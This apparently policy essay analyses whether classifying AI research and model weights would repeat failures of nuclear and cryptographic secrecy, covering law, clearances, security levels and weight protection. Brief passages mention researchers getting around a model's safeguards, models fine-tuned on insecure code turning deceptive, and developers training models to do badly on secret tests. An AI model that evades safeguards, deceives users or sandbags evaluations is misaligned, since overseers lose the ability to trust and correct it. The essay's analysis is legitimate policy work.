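Classifying a whole field can also hinder the scientists who are cleared to work in it. In 1970 Frederick Seitz's task force warned that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review". It added that secrecy frustrates researchers and slows the flow of information within the country. In an invented example, a hundred specialists can read an open paper on radar, but only five are cleared for the Heron programme. If every specialist reads the work and judges it independently, an error that one in fifty would notice has an 87 percent chance of being caught in the open paper and about a 10 percent chance in the classified programme.

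Narath's group gave some support to this view. Weapons designers had once been almost the only people with access to massive computers, but by the 1990s many research centres had similar machines. The group expected uncleared researchers to help improve and check some of the weapons laboratories' methods. It also thought that talented scientists would be more willing to join those laboratories if they could publish and win recognition from their peers. These were the judgements of experienced people, and neither the group nor Seitz's task force measured how much secrecy slows research.

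In the early 1980s officials feared that American universities were helping the Soviet armed forces. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to investigate. The Corson report of 1982 found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities or open scientific exchange. The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted.

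President Reagan largely adopted this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985. The results of federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, were to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required controls, agencies were to use formal classification. An official therefore had to make a decision and defend it, instead of leaving researchers to guess what an agency might object to. The directive left existing statutory restrictions in place, including those in the Atomic Energy Act and the export laws.

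### How long a field can stay secret

The department's review group sorted information by how well secrecy can protect it. A military plan is easiest to protect, because it exists only in the minds and papers of the people who made it. A foreign physicist can't deduce that the Navy has decided to switch Heron off on Tuesday. A fact of nature is much harder to protect, because anyone with enough skill can discover it. Technical know-how falls in between. There may be several ways to build a good receiver, so a rival may search for years without finding the Navy's, or may quickly find a different one that works just as well.

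For a fact of nature, much depends on how many outsiders are looking. If n teams each have an independent chance r of finding it in a given year, then

chance that someone finds it within a year = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 5 percent and only two teams can do the work, the chance is just under 10 percent a year, and the secret should last about ten years on average. With a hundred teams, the chance is over 99 percent, and the secret should last about a year. Cryptography became more like the hundred-team case as universities took it up. Knowledge that comes only from exploding nuclear weapons is an extreme version of the two-team case. The Department of Energy judged that it may stay protected for long periods even though others could in theory discover it.

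Engineering detail can stay secret even when an enemy has the product. During the Second World War the Navy developed a paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. A Navy patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to analyse and copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application would disclose "the complete story". Defenders of nuclear secrecy therefore have a good reply to the Morland case. Morland published principles, but a bomb-maker also needs designs, materials, test results and manufacturing methods.

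It is harder to establish how much the secrecy slowed other countries. Warren pointed out that more than a quarter of a century after the first American test in 1952, only five countries had a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had tested a comparable weapon by 1955, Britain by 1957, China by 1967 and France by 1968. Secrecy may have lengthened some of those gaps, but countries also needed fissile material, industry and a reason to want the weapon. Narath's group claimed only that classification could delay a country's first simple atomic bomb, not prevent it, and could make more advanced ones significantly slower and more expensive to develop.

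The value of a delay also depends on who is trying to catch up. The Soviet Union already understood old American bomb designs, so protecting them from Soviet spies had become a low priority. After the Cold War, the main concern was less advanced countries and terrorists, who might find a simple old design more useful than a modern one. The National Research Council therefore considered it essential to protect these old designs, even though it wanted much less secrecy overall.

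Secrecy over a whole field also depends on controlling the people who work in it. Weapons scientists hold clearances, have signed agreements and can lose their careers if they disclose secrets. Morland, Hansen and the mathematicians had signed no such agreements. McCloskey told the House hearing that the Energy Department could not review private citizens' work in advance without losing its ability to do its basic job. The department therefore had to wait until someone was about to publish, and it confirmed the work's value by going to court.

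## Whether classifying AI research would repeat these failures

Private companies do most of the work on the most capable AI systems, and most of their researchers have never promised the government secrecy. In that respect these researchers are more like the university cryptographers of the 1970s than the weapons scientists at Los Alamos. But the companies already hide many of their methods from competitors as trade secrets, so classification would often replace one kind of secrecy with another. It would add government vetting, secure rooms and criminal penalties, along with the weaknesses of the classification system.

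### What the government could classify

Obama's 2009 classification order doesn't cover research that a company does independently, with its own money and computers. Even where the order applies, its exemption for basic science would protect an abstract theorem about learning better than a method for training a model to attack computer networks.

The government could bring more AI research under classification through contracts. If the Pentagon pays a company to train a model, an official may be able to classify the methods its staff develop for the model. The same staff would probably want to use those methods in the company's commercial models, so lawyers would have to argue over where the government's secret ended and the company's own research began. The government could settle the argument by buying the company or taking control of it, but either would be drastic. The government used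 the Invention Secrecy Act against two cryptographic inventions in the 1970s, but the act works through patent applications, so a company can avoid it by not applying for a patent.

The government would probably need a new law to classify a company's own research against the company's will. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study by researchers at two organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, found no existing authority for it. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and AI research would almost certainly count as one. An AI order by President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies the military needs. Mark and Scher thought this a risky basis for classification, because Congress wrote the law to increase supplies and not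 to restrict them.

A new law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment protects academic research on AI, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Classifying a document as Secret doesn't by itself stop a newspaper from publishing it, as the Pentagon Papers case showed, so the government would have to ask a court to forbid publication. The court would normally require proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The only court to have ruled directly on born-classified information was Judge Robert Warren's, in the Progressive case, and no higher court ruled on his decision.

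Warren could rely on the known destructiveness of the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, knew of no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. The government might now cite recent models' skill at breaking into computers, but it would have to connect that danger to the particular paper or method it wanted to suppress. It would also find training algorithms harder to suppress than finished models, because people write algorithms for other people to read and discuss. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says the legal status of model weights is unclear.

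Some AI research may already be born classified. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs. Zhang and Henderson also worry that AI systems doing scientific research on their own could reconstruct nuclear secrets along the way.

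Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's public warnings about nuclear risk could help prove that it had reason to expect harm to the United States, which is one of the Atomic Energy Act's tests for punishing a disclosure. If they are right, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to warn the public less. The Act does not cover ordinary AI training methods, just as it did not cover cryptography.

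### A classified test and an unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks, but it doesn't classify anyone's research. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

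The test is a fairly ordinary use of classification. The government produces it, so Obama's order applies, and the damage from disclosure is easy to describe. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most.

The framework for reviewing models was due on 1 August. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed a framework with the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October and describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The unpublished framework may not be classified. If officials withhold it without classifying it, they need not describe the damage disclosure would cause or set a date for release, so the public has even fewer safeguards than it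 has against overclassification.

Semafor's columnist, in a qualified defence, agreed that nobody would accept secret tests for drugs or cars, but thought the government probably had little to hide yet because the science of AI safety was so immature. He thought the review's real use was to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to keep a particular model's results secret, but a weaker reason to hide the rules that decide which models the government reviews.

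Critics have mostly asked for those rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models and that some technical detail should be secret. She points out that export rules have included public thresholds for decades, such as encryption key length, while the assessment methods have stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish which kinds of capability trigger a review and how long a review can last. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to avoid the ordinary rulemaking process.

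On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed how far that discretion could go by using export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a White House official described the ban as a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House also asked OpenAI in June to limit its next model to users the government approved.

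Companies that take part may also have to answer more detailed questions about how they design and train their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It warns that collecting such details in government systems could make those systems a target. A spy might then need to break into only one agency instead of several companies. The order requires protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, but their strength depends on a framework that outsiders can't read.

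### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Reports in July 2026 that intelligence officials had compared AI to nuclear weapons trace back to a speech that CIA director John Ratcliffe gave in Washington on 30 June. In the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, which the CIA posted on 16 July, Ratcliffe (2026) recalled discussing the most advanced models with the president's security and economic advisers. He said it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

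*CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described the remark as a tacit defence of the administration's recent hard line. Ratcliffe was speaking about what finished models can do, and did not propose classifying AI research. Most of his speech was about how the CIA could buy and use models faster.

Even if the models are that dangerous, nuclear secrecy may be a poor guide to protecting the research behind them. A country that learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced AI also needs scarce equipment, mainly large numbers of specialised chips, but Mark and Scher expect the barriers to be much lower than for nuclear weapons. They also expect them to fall as researchers find ways to do more with less computing. They consider the Atomic Energy Act the best legal precedent for classifying AI research, but think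 secrecy would be very hard to enforce when anyone can share research from a personal computer.

### What a training method is worth

The case for secrecy is strongest for training methods, because a method may be worth more to a rival than any one model. Suppose a company finds a way to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given quality. A rival that learns the method can use it on every model it trains. If the rival had planned to spend $1 billion on computing for each of its next four models, it would save $2 billion. If it instead stole the company's newest model, that model would be out of date when the company released the next one.

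The method could also undo export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and halving the computing each model needs has much the same effect as doubling the number of chips. A government that restricts chips therefore has some reason to care about the methods as well.

A case from the history of physics supports this argument. Before the American government took over atomic research, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb. Mark and Scher, drawing on a history of classification, recount that one unpublished paper showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Publishing the paper would have corrected their error, although secrecy might not have made the difference,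 since they could have caught the error themselves.

Szilard and his colleagues hid a few results whose importance they understood. A supporter of wholesale classification could reply that AI researchers often can't tell in advance which results will matter. A minor trick for keeping training stable might prove essential to a much larger model a year later. Albert Narath's review group said that classifying everything in nuclear research had made sense while nobody knew where the work would lead, and AI may be at that stage now.

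A method is also very hard to guard. It might fit in a paragraph, and a researcher who changes jobs can carry it in her head. Other teams may discover it independently, as happened repeatedly in cryptography. Secrecy could still be useful, since even a year's delay could be valuable, but these problems limit how much an expensive system of safes and clearances can add to what a company already does.

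### Five million records a year

The dilution argument says that protection gets thinner as the number of secrets grows. Wholesale classification of AI research would test it quickly. Suppose the rule covered 2,000 researchers, each of whom made ten records a day, such as changes to code, notes on an experiment or messages to colleagues. Over 250 working days they would produce

2,000 × 10 × 250 = 5 million records

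That is more than the 3.5 million classification actions the whole government reported for 1995. It is only about a tenth of the 2017 total, but that total includes many emails, and 2,000 people would be a tiny fraction of the government's workforce.

If deciding how to mark each record took ten minutes, a researcher who produced ten records a day would spend 100 minutes on it, or about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Nobody would accept that for long, so software would probably stamp everything Secret by default, as hurried officials already do by hand.

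AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, would make the total much larger. If each researcher ran ten agents and each agent produced 100 records a day, the agents would add 500 million records a year, ten times the government's total for 2017. ISOO, whose inspectors read 161 documents in fiscal 2024, usually aims to inspect 1 percent of records. For the researchers' own 5 million records, that would be 50,000 a year, which two inspectors could read at 100 a day each. Including the agents' records would require about 200 inspectors.

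Software could do much of the marking and checking without the fear for their careers that leads clerks to overclassify. But an official would have to decide how readily the software classifies records, and would have the same reasons as a clerk to make it classify too much. One bad setting would then affect hundreds of millions of records, much as one bad line in a classification guide affects every document that people mark from it.

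The problem is smaller than the number of records suggests, because many of them would repeat the same secret and cost little to store. The greater danger is that nobody could tell which records needed attention. Suppose the company has 20 methods that a rival would want badly, and 500 records describe each method. Those 10,000 records would be one in 500 of the researchers' 5 million, and they would carry the same stamp as routine messages, such as one about a broken printer driver.

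The company could put the 20 methods in compartments, with a short list of readers for each. This would protect the methods just as well if the other 4,990,000 records were unclassified. Compartments are therefore the best answer to dilution, and they also remove most of the reason for classifying the whole field. The remaining reasons are that the other records might reveal the methods when combined, or that one of those records might turn out to matter later.

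A temporary hold would deal with the second possibility while restricting fewer records. The rule could classify every new record for 90 days and then declassify it unless an official gave a reason to keep it classified. At 5 million records a year, about 1.2 million would be restricted at any time. Under the ten-year default in Obama's order, the number would reach 50 million. A hold would give experts time to notice an important result, though 90 days would be too short for a trick whose value took a year to appear.

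Classification guides for AI research would also be hard to keep current. The Energy Department could maintain hundreds of guides because nuclear weapons designs changed slowly, but agencies let guides go out of date even in fields that change much more slowly than AI. Officials would have to specify which AI methods were secret while researchers elsewhere were publishing new ones. If they wrote a guide broadly enough to last, for instance by including all methods that make training more efficient, it would cover much that graduate students already know.

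### What researchers would think of the stamp

Needless secrets may also make people careless with real ones. If only one classified record in 500 would harm anyone if released, a researcher who had only the stamp to go by would have little reason to handle any given record carefully. The Heron engineer in the earlier example stopped going back to the secure room once fewer than one in 25 of his papers seemed sensitive.

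AI researchers would probably rely on classification stamps less than most officials do, because they understand their own work and can usually see that a method which halves the cost of training is more valuable than a note about a printer. Like the nurses who ignored most alarms but responded to the dangerous ones, they might handle trivial records casually but still take care with important ones. Many would also want to protect their employer's lead for reasons unrelated to the government.

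Researchers would be less reliable at judging which scattered clues reveal a secret. An expert who knows a method well may not notice that a chart of computing costs reveals it to another expert. Researchers would also often see a classified idea appear in a public paper, and would have to keep treating it as secret while students abroad discussed it freely. Government contractors faced the same absurdity in the 1990s over figures that had appeared in trade magazines, and in AI it could happen every week.

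The threat of punishment might keep researchers careful even if they didn't respect the rules. But Mark and Scher point out that the government rarely prosecutes people for leaking Restricted Data, partly because a trial could reveal more secrets. Agencies prefer administrative penalties, such as revoking a clearance. Losing a clearance would frighten a researcher if all advanced AI work in the country required one, but much less if she could take a job abroad or in a field of AI that the rule didn't cover.

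### Clearances and the four-month lag

The number of new clearances seems the least serious of the three problems. If 2,000 researchers needed 10,000 engineers, data-centre staff, lawyers, suppliers and others to support them, the government would have to clear 12,000 people, less than a third of 1 percent of the 4.24 million who held clearances in 2019. A rule that also covered universities and small companies would add many more, but the national total would hardly be the main concern.

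The number of people with access to each method would matter more. At the same rate of betrayal, a method that all 2,000 researchers could see would be 40 times as exposed as one that only 50 could see. A company can limit access this way without classification, and the government has often failed to limit access to classified information. Clearing every researcher might even make things worse if managers treated a clearance as permission to see everything.

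Delay could do more harm than the numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged about four months behind the best closed ones. The government's security procedures often take longer than that. Ratcliffe said that the CIA used to take up to 24 months to buy new technology and at least nine more for a security assessment, by which time the technology was out of date. He aims to complete most purchases within six months.

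Those times are for products, but vetting people is slow too. If a clearance took six months, a new researcher would still be waiting two months after open models had caught up with the best model available when she applied. A company with a few secret projects could give her other work in the meantime, but there would be very little of it if the whole field were secret.

Secrets about training may last longer than the four-month lag, which measures how long open models take to reach the same level of capability. They can reach it without learning the secret. Suppose a company uses a secret method to train a model for $500 million, and four months later an open developer matches it by spending $1 billion. The lag is four months, but the method is still secret and would still halve the open developer's costs.

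A secret can also last for a shorter time than the lag. If a university publishes a method a week after a company finds it, the secret has lasted a week, but an open developer may still need a year to obtain the chips and train a model with it. Comparing released models also leaves out whatever companies have built but not released. Measuring how long methods stay secret would require records of when a company first found each method and when others found or copied it, and companies have good reasons not to publish those dates.

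The lag is more useful for judging how quickly the rules would need to change. Mark and Scher write that a federal agency can take more than half a year just to get approval for a new set of questions to companies, and that public comment and White House review can add months to each new rule. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these delays. That would let the agency keep up with the technology, but outsiders would have fewer chances to object that a rule covered too much.

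### Foreign staff

The government normally grants security clearances only to American citizens. A company whose research became classified would therefore have to remove many of its foreign researchers from their own work, regardless of their records. If 800 of the 2,000 researchers were foreign nationals (a number invented for illustration), the company would lose two-fifths of its research staff at once.

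The Fable 5 episode briefly showed the problem. The Commerce Department's ban on foreign nationals applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The ban used the deemed export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States like sending it abroad. On ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, recalled that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

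Excluding foreign staff could make some secrets safer. A foreign government can threaten a researcher's family at home, and it may find its own citizens easier to approach. Removing 800 foreign researchers from a staff of 2,000 would cut the expected number of betrayals by 40 percent if foreign and American researchers were equally likely to betray secrets, and by more if the foreign researchers were more likely to.

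But the 800 would still know the company's methods after classification cut off their access to its files. Some would look for work at laboratories in other countries, where their knowledge would be most useful to a rival and American law would be hardest to enforce against them. By forcing them out to protect its lead, the government might send abroad the methods it wanted to keep.

Export licences are less crude than clearances because officials can grant them for a particular person and technology. The government could allow a foreign researcher to work on making models more reliable while keeping him out of a compartment on efficient training. Officials would have to know which methods mattered, and if they did, they would have less need to classify the whole field.

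### Critics and safety researchers

Outsiders helped expose and then dispute the concerns about Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon reportedly got around the model's safeguards and had it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders said the same in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. Even if they were wrong, people outside the government could try the models and argue about the danger, which they could not have done if the models and the research had been secret.

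Some of that scrutiny has already become harder. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed his order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. An attacker might learn from a full assessment which weakness to exploit. A summary of how many models the center tested and what it concluded would reveal much less, and would let others notice if its conclusions looked wrong.

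Classifying research on AI safety can hurt the country that does it, even if the secrets never leak. A company loses some of its advantage if a rival copies its efficient training method, but it may gain if the rival copies its method for preventing a model from deceiving users, because an accident at the rival could harm everyone.

The two kinds of research are hard to separate. Mark and Scher cite experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure computer code and found that some became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. The finding is both an explanation of how training works and a warning to every developer about a side effect. If a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act had classified all data concerning the training of advanced models, the finding would have been secret as soon as the researchers saw their results. Anyone who wanted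 to warn other laboratories would have had to ask for its release first.

A few safety findings could do harm if published. A reliable method for removing a model's safeguards is useful both to the people who repair them and to anyone who wants help with a cyberattack. An official could describe the damage from publishing it, and could release the method once developers had fixed the weakness. Software companies often handle security flaws in much the same way, without making all software research secret.

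Some people who favour classification would not object to slower research. Mark and Scher mainly worry that companies may build AI systems that nobody can control, and they would have researchers release their findings only after the government had declassified them. If all advanced AI research is dangerous, a rule that obstructs it may serve its purpose. But American secrecy would slow American laboratories directly and foreign ones only to the extent that they learn from American work. Classification gives the United States no power over foreign laboratories, so a policy meant to slow everyone down would also need some other way to restrain them.

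## Whether classifying model weights would repeat these failures

A researcher can remember a training method but not a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. A company stores the weights in a file, and anyone who has the file, the model's basic design and enough computing power can run the model. RAND (2024), a research institute that advises governments, noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the files for the most capable models were terabytes in size, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Someone is also in charge of each file, so an official can identify it, ask who holds it and count the copies.

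Outside teams have practically no chance of independently arriving at a model's exact weights, however many try, because the weights depend on the training data, random starting values and countless small choices. But rivals can train a different model that works just as well, so the weights can stay secret for decades after the model's abilities have become common.

The case for guarding model weights is that a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training the model and escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the company applies to its customers. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. RAND also counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

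As with AI research, the government would probably need a new law, a contract or control of the company before it could classify a company's weights. Even then, it would have to decide which files to classify.

### From one file to thousands

A company rarely has just one file for a model. During training it saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, in case the computers fail. Afterwards it trains the model a little further for particular uses such as programming, which is called fine-tuning. It compresses the tuned versions, for instance by rounding the weights, so that they run on fewer chips. Then it copies them to the data centres that serve its customers.

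An official would have good reason to include most of these files. A compressed version may do nearly everything the original does, so it would be worth stealing too. Derivative classification would also apply the original's marking to these files.

Suppose a company makes ten tuned versions of a model, compresses each into four forms, and keeps every form at fifteen sites:

10 × 4 × 15 = 600 copies

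If the company trains six models a year, it adds 3,600 copies a year. At any time, 18,000 copies are secret if each stays secret for five years, or 1,800 if secrecy lapses after six months. These figures are invented, but five years is only half the default period in Obama's order.

Checkpoints would add to the total. A company that saved one every six hours during 90 days of training would have 360 for each model, or 10,800 for 30 models over five years. The early ones are nearly worthless, while the last few may be almost as good as the finished model. An official in a hurry would find it easier to classify them all than to decide which ones are valuable.

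It is harder to decide whether classification should cover distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one, so the new model can have many of the old one's abilities without containing its weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reported that OpenAI had suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by distilling OpenAI's o1. A rule that covered distilled models would apply to models made by customers and foreigners, but a rule that excluded them would let a company leave its own small copies unguarded, even if they were nearly as capable as the original. Under either rule, keeping the original weights secret wouldn't stop outsiders from distilling the model as long as the company sold access to its answers.

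The start date of the secrecy period also matters. If every tuned version gets its own five years, a company restarts the period whenever it retunes an old model, much as a reply to a classified email becomes a new classified email. Counting from the date of the original model would prevent this, but it would end the secrecy too soon for a company that spent two years turning an old model into a far better one.

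### Guards at fifteen sites

Classifying weights would add too few files to dilute protection much. Even 18,000 copies are far fewer than the 5 million records a year in the earlier example of classified AI research, and a computer can track them. Every night, it can calculate a fingerprint for each file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with a register. This check would miss copies made on unlisted computers, but it is much more than inspectors can do for paper documents.

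The company can afford only so much protection at each site. Suppose it spends $150 million a year guarding its weights at fifteen sites, or $10 million per site. Ending secrecy after six months cuts the number of secret copies by nine-tenths, but the newest models still run at all fifteen sites, so each site still gets $10 million. If the company kept its secret models at only three sites, each would get $50 million, but the company might then be unable to serve all its customers.

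Expiry helps differently, by keeping the number of secure sites from growing. The company has 30 secret models under a five-year rule and 3 under a six-month rule. It could run the other 27 on ordinary computers or delete them without special precautions. If they stayed secret, it would have to guard them or destroy them, and perhaps destroy the disks that had held them too, just as the manufacturer of the radar-absorbing tiles couldn't simply throw away his scrap.

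### Old models under lock and key

Whether needless secrecy would make staff careless depends on what share of the files seems worth guarding. Under the five-year rule, one in ten copies (1,800 of 18,000) belongs to a model from the last six months. That is above the Heron engineer's threshold of one in 25, so by that standard the company's staff would still take care. Adding all the checkpoints lowers the share to one in 16, still above the threshold, assuming that none of the checkpoints is worth stealing.

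A broad definition would do more damage. If the law covered every trained model, and researchers trained 5,000 small experimental ones a year, there would be another 25,000 secret files after five years. Only one secret file in 30 would be a copy of a current major model. Adding sites doesn't lower this share, because it multiplies the valuable and worthless files equally.

Staff would also know which models anyone could download. If open models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, a typical model classified under the five-year rule would have a free equivalent for 56 of its 60 months of secrecy. Under the six-month rule, it would have one for two of the six months. These figures somewhat overstate how pointless the secrecy would be, because the classified model might still have a dangerous skill that the open one lacked.

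Staff who felt contempt for the rules might take a classified report home in a bag, but most could not copy model weights, because the computer would block them. The concern is administrators who can override the block. One of them might move a three-year-old model to an ordinary computer because the secure ones are full, find that nothing bad happens, and later do the same with a new model.

### Who can reach the file

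Many of the people who would need security clearances never work on AI. Suppose each of the fifteen sites employs 200 guards, electricians and technicians, for 3,000 in all. The AI company rents its computers from a cloud company, where 1,500 engineers maintain the machines and their software. At the AI company, 500 engineers train the models and keep them running. That would make 5,000 people, or about one for every 850 who held clearances in 2019.

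Declassifying model weights after six months would not greatly reduce the number of people who need clearances, since every site would still hold current models. Using three sites instead of fifteen would cut the site staff from 3,000 to 600. A company with data centres abroad might have to move its models to the United States, because the government normally clears only American citizens.

The number of people who can copy the weights matters more for the weights' safety. At the invented rate used earlier, one betrayal a year for every 100,000 people, 5,000 people who could all copy the file would produce one theft every 20 years on average. If only 50 could copy it, there would be one every 2,000 years. Access is easier to limit this way for weights than for research. RAND found that most uses of a model don't require staff to read the full file, so a company can give them an interface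 that runs the model without letting them copy it. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups working directly on the most advanced models.

A law could easily lose this advantage by requiring a clearance for everyone who enters a building where weights are stored. That would repeat the old practice of clearing cafeteria workers in case they saw a secret. For an electrician who can reach a locked cabinet but not its contents, an escort is more useful than a field investigation.

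### The copy at Los Alamos

One set of commercial weights has already entered a classified system. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year and was now running OpenAI's o3 model.

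OpenAI and the laboratory described the network as classified, or the work as related to national security, but neither described the weights that way. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI's representatives brought the weights in May, in locked metal briefcases and with an armed escort. Scientists used the model for many kinds of research until August, when Venado moved to the secure network so that they could also use it for weapons work. If that order of events is right, the same file was probably on the machine before and after the move. OpenAI was also running o3 for paying customers, so moving one computer to another network could hardly have made the weights a government secret.

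The copy may still have needed the same handling as a secret. Security staff commonly treat storage that has been connected to a classified system as classified, because secrets may have reached it. In that case, an identical file in a commercial data centre would not need the protection that the disk does.

Using a model for secret work doesn't normally change its weights either. If a scientist asks the model how plutonium ages in a warhead, her question and the answer may both be classified, but the computer stores them separately from the weights.

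Training on secret data changes a model's weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that the three laboratories trained together. Each laboratory kept its own data and sent the others only its updated weights, which software then averaged into a single model. An official in charge of the government's nuclear weapons computing said the government would need to keep retraining models on classified datasets. If a model trained on the results of nuclear tests could repeat them, its weights would contain those results in a form no human reader could recognise.

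This would create overclassification that is especially hard to undo. Nobody can find one secret in a weight file and black it out, as a reviewer can with a paragraph in a report before releasing the rest. The whole file would have to be classified at the level of the most sensitive thing in it, as the agency's family-day memo was because of one name. If the secret was Restricted Data, the file would also have no default release date. The laboratories could limit the damage by keeping an untouched copy of the original model and training only a separate copy on secrets.

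None of these reasons would justify classifying OpenAI's own copies of o3. The armed escort also shows that a company can closely guard weights that are still unclassified. The transfer probably required few new clearances, because nuclear laboratories already employ many cleared scientists, but it did harm open science. According to Vox, moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of research projects, which was one big reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret work.

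### Protection matched to the thief

Classification levels depend on how much harm disclosure would do, whereas RAND's five security levels depend on how capable an attacker they should stop. RAND developed them after interviewing 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs and untargeted attacks, and Level 5 the most capable spy agencies, which may recruit insiders and tamper with equipment as well as hack.

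The levels are a fairly good answer to the dilution argument because a company can choose a high level for one model and a low one for the rest. RAND left out models whose weights weren't critical to protect, and noted that securing copies of an already public model has no value. It did not specify which future models would be dangerous enough to need each level, so someone still has to judge that.

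The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, has written more detailed rules for the top level. It wants companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March 2026 and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

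Under the draft, a company would keep the weights of its most important models in "weight enclaves", closed areas within a network that has no connection to the outside. Each enclave would be in one building and run only approved software. A physical limit on how fast data could leave would protect the weights even if other defences failed. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to send out a 2-terabyte file. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut that to about six days, which is another reason to guard the compressed versions.

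Such a network suits a model that the company uses only for its own research, but not one that customers reach over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly had in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best models might be worth more to use internally than to sell. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the same level, partly because AI will also help attackers with fewer resources.

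A company that sets its own security levels has different incentives from the clerk who stamps a harmless memo. It has little reason to protect a model too much, because it pays for unnecessary security and loses customers if it cuts the model off from the internet. But it may protect the model too little, because if thieves use it to attack other people's computers, most of the harm falls on others. A government official who set the level would have the same incentives as the clerk, because the official would be blamed for a theft but the company would pay for excessive protection.

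### Labels inside the laboratory

The draft also uses five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, to decide how thoroughly a company vets and monitors its staff. SenL-1 requires only basic checks. The top levels require interviews with the employee and people who know them. Only someone at SenL-5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even then two people must be present. A company security officer, rather than a government inspector, approves the building.

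The forum user luiscosio, who helped with the scheme, described labels for things as well as people. Staff would label weights, training data, tests and other items by how dangerous they are. Each label would determine who could open the item, where it could run and what the computer would record.

These labels could reduce both carelessness and the number of people with access. A computer can enforce a label even if the reader thinks it is silly, whereas a Secret stamp on paper works only if the reader obeys it. Enforced labels can also let an engineer work on a model's code without giving her access to its weights. But staff would have the clerk's usual reasons for choosing too high a level.

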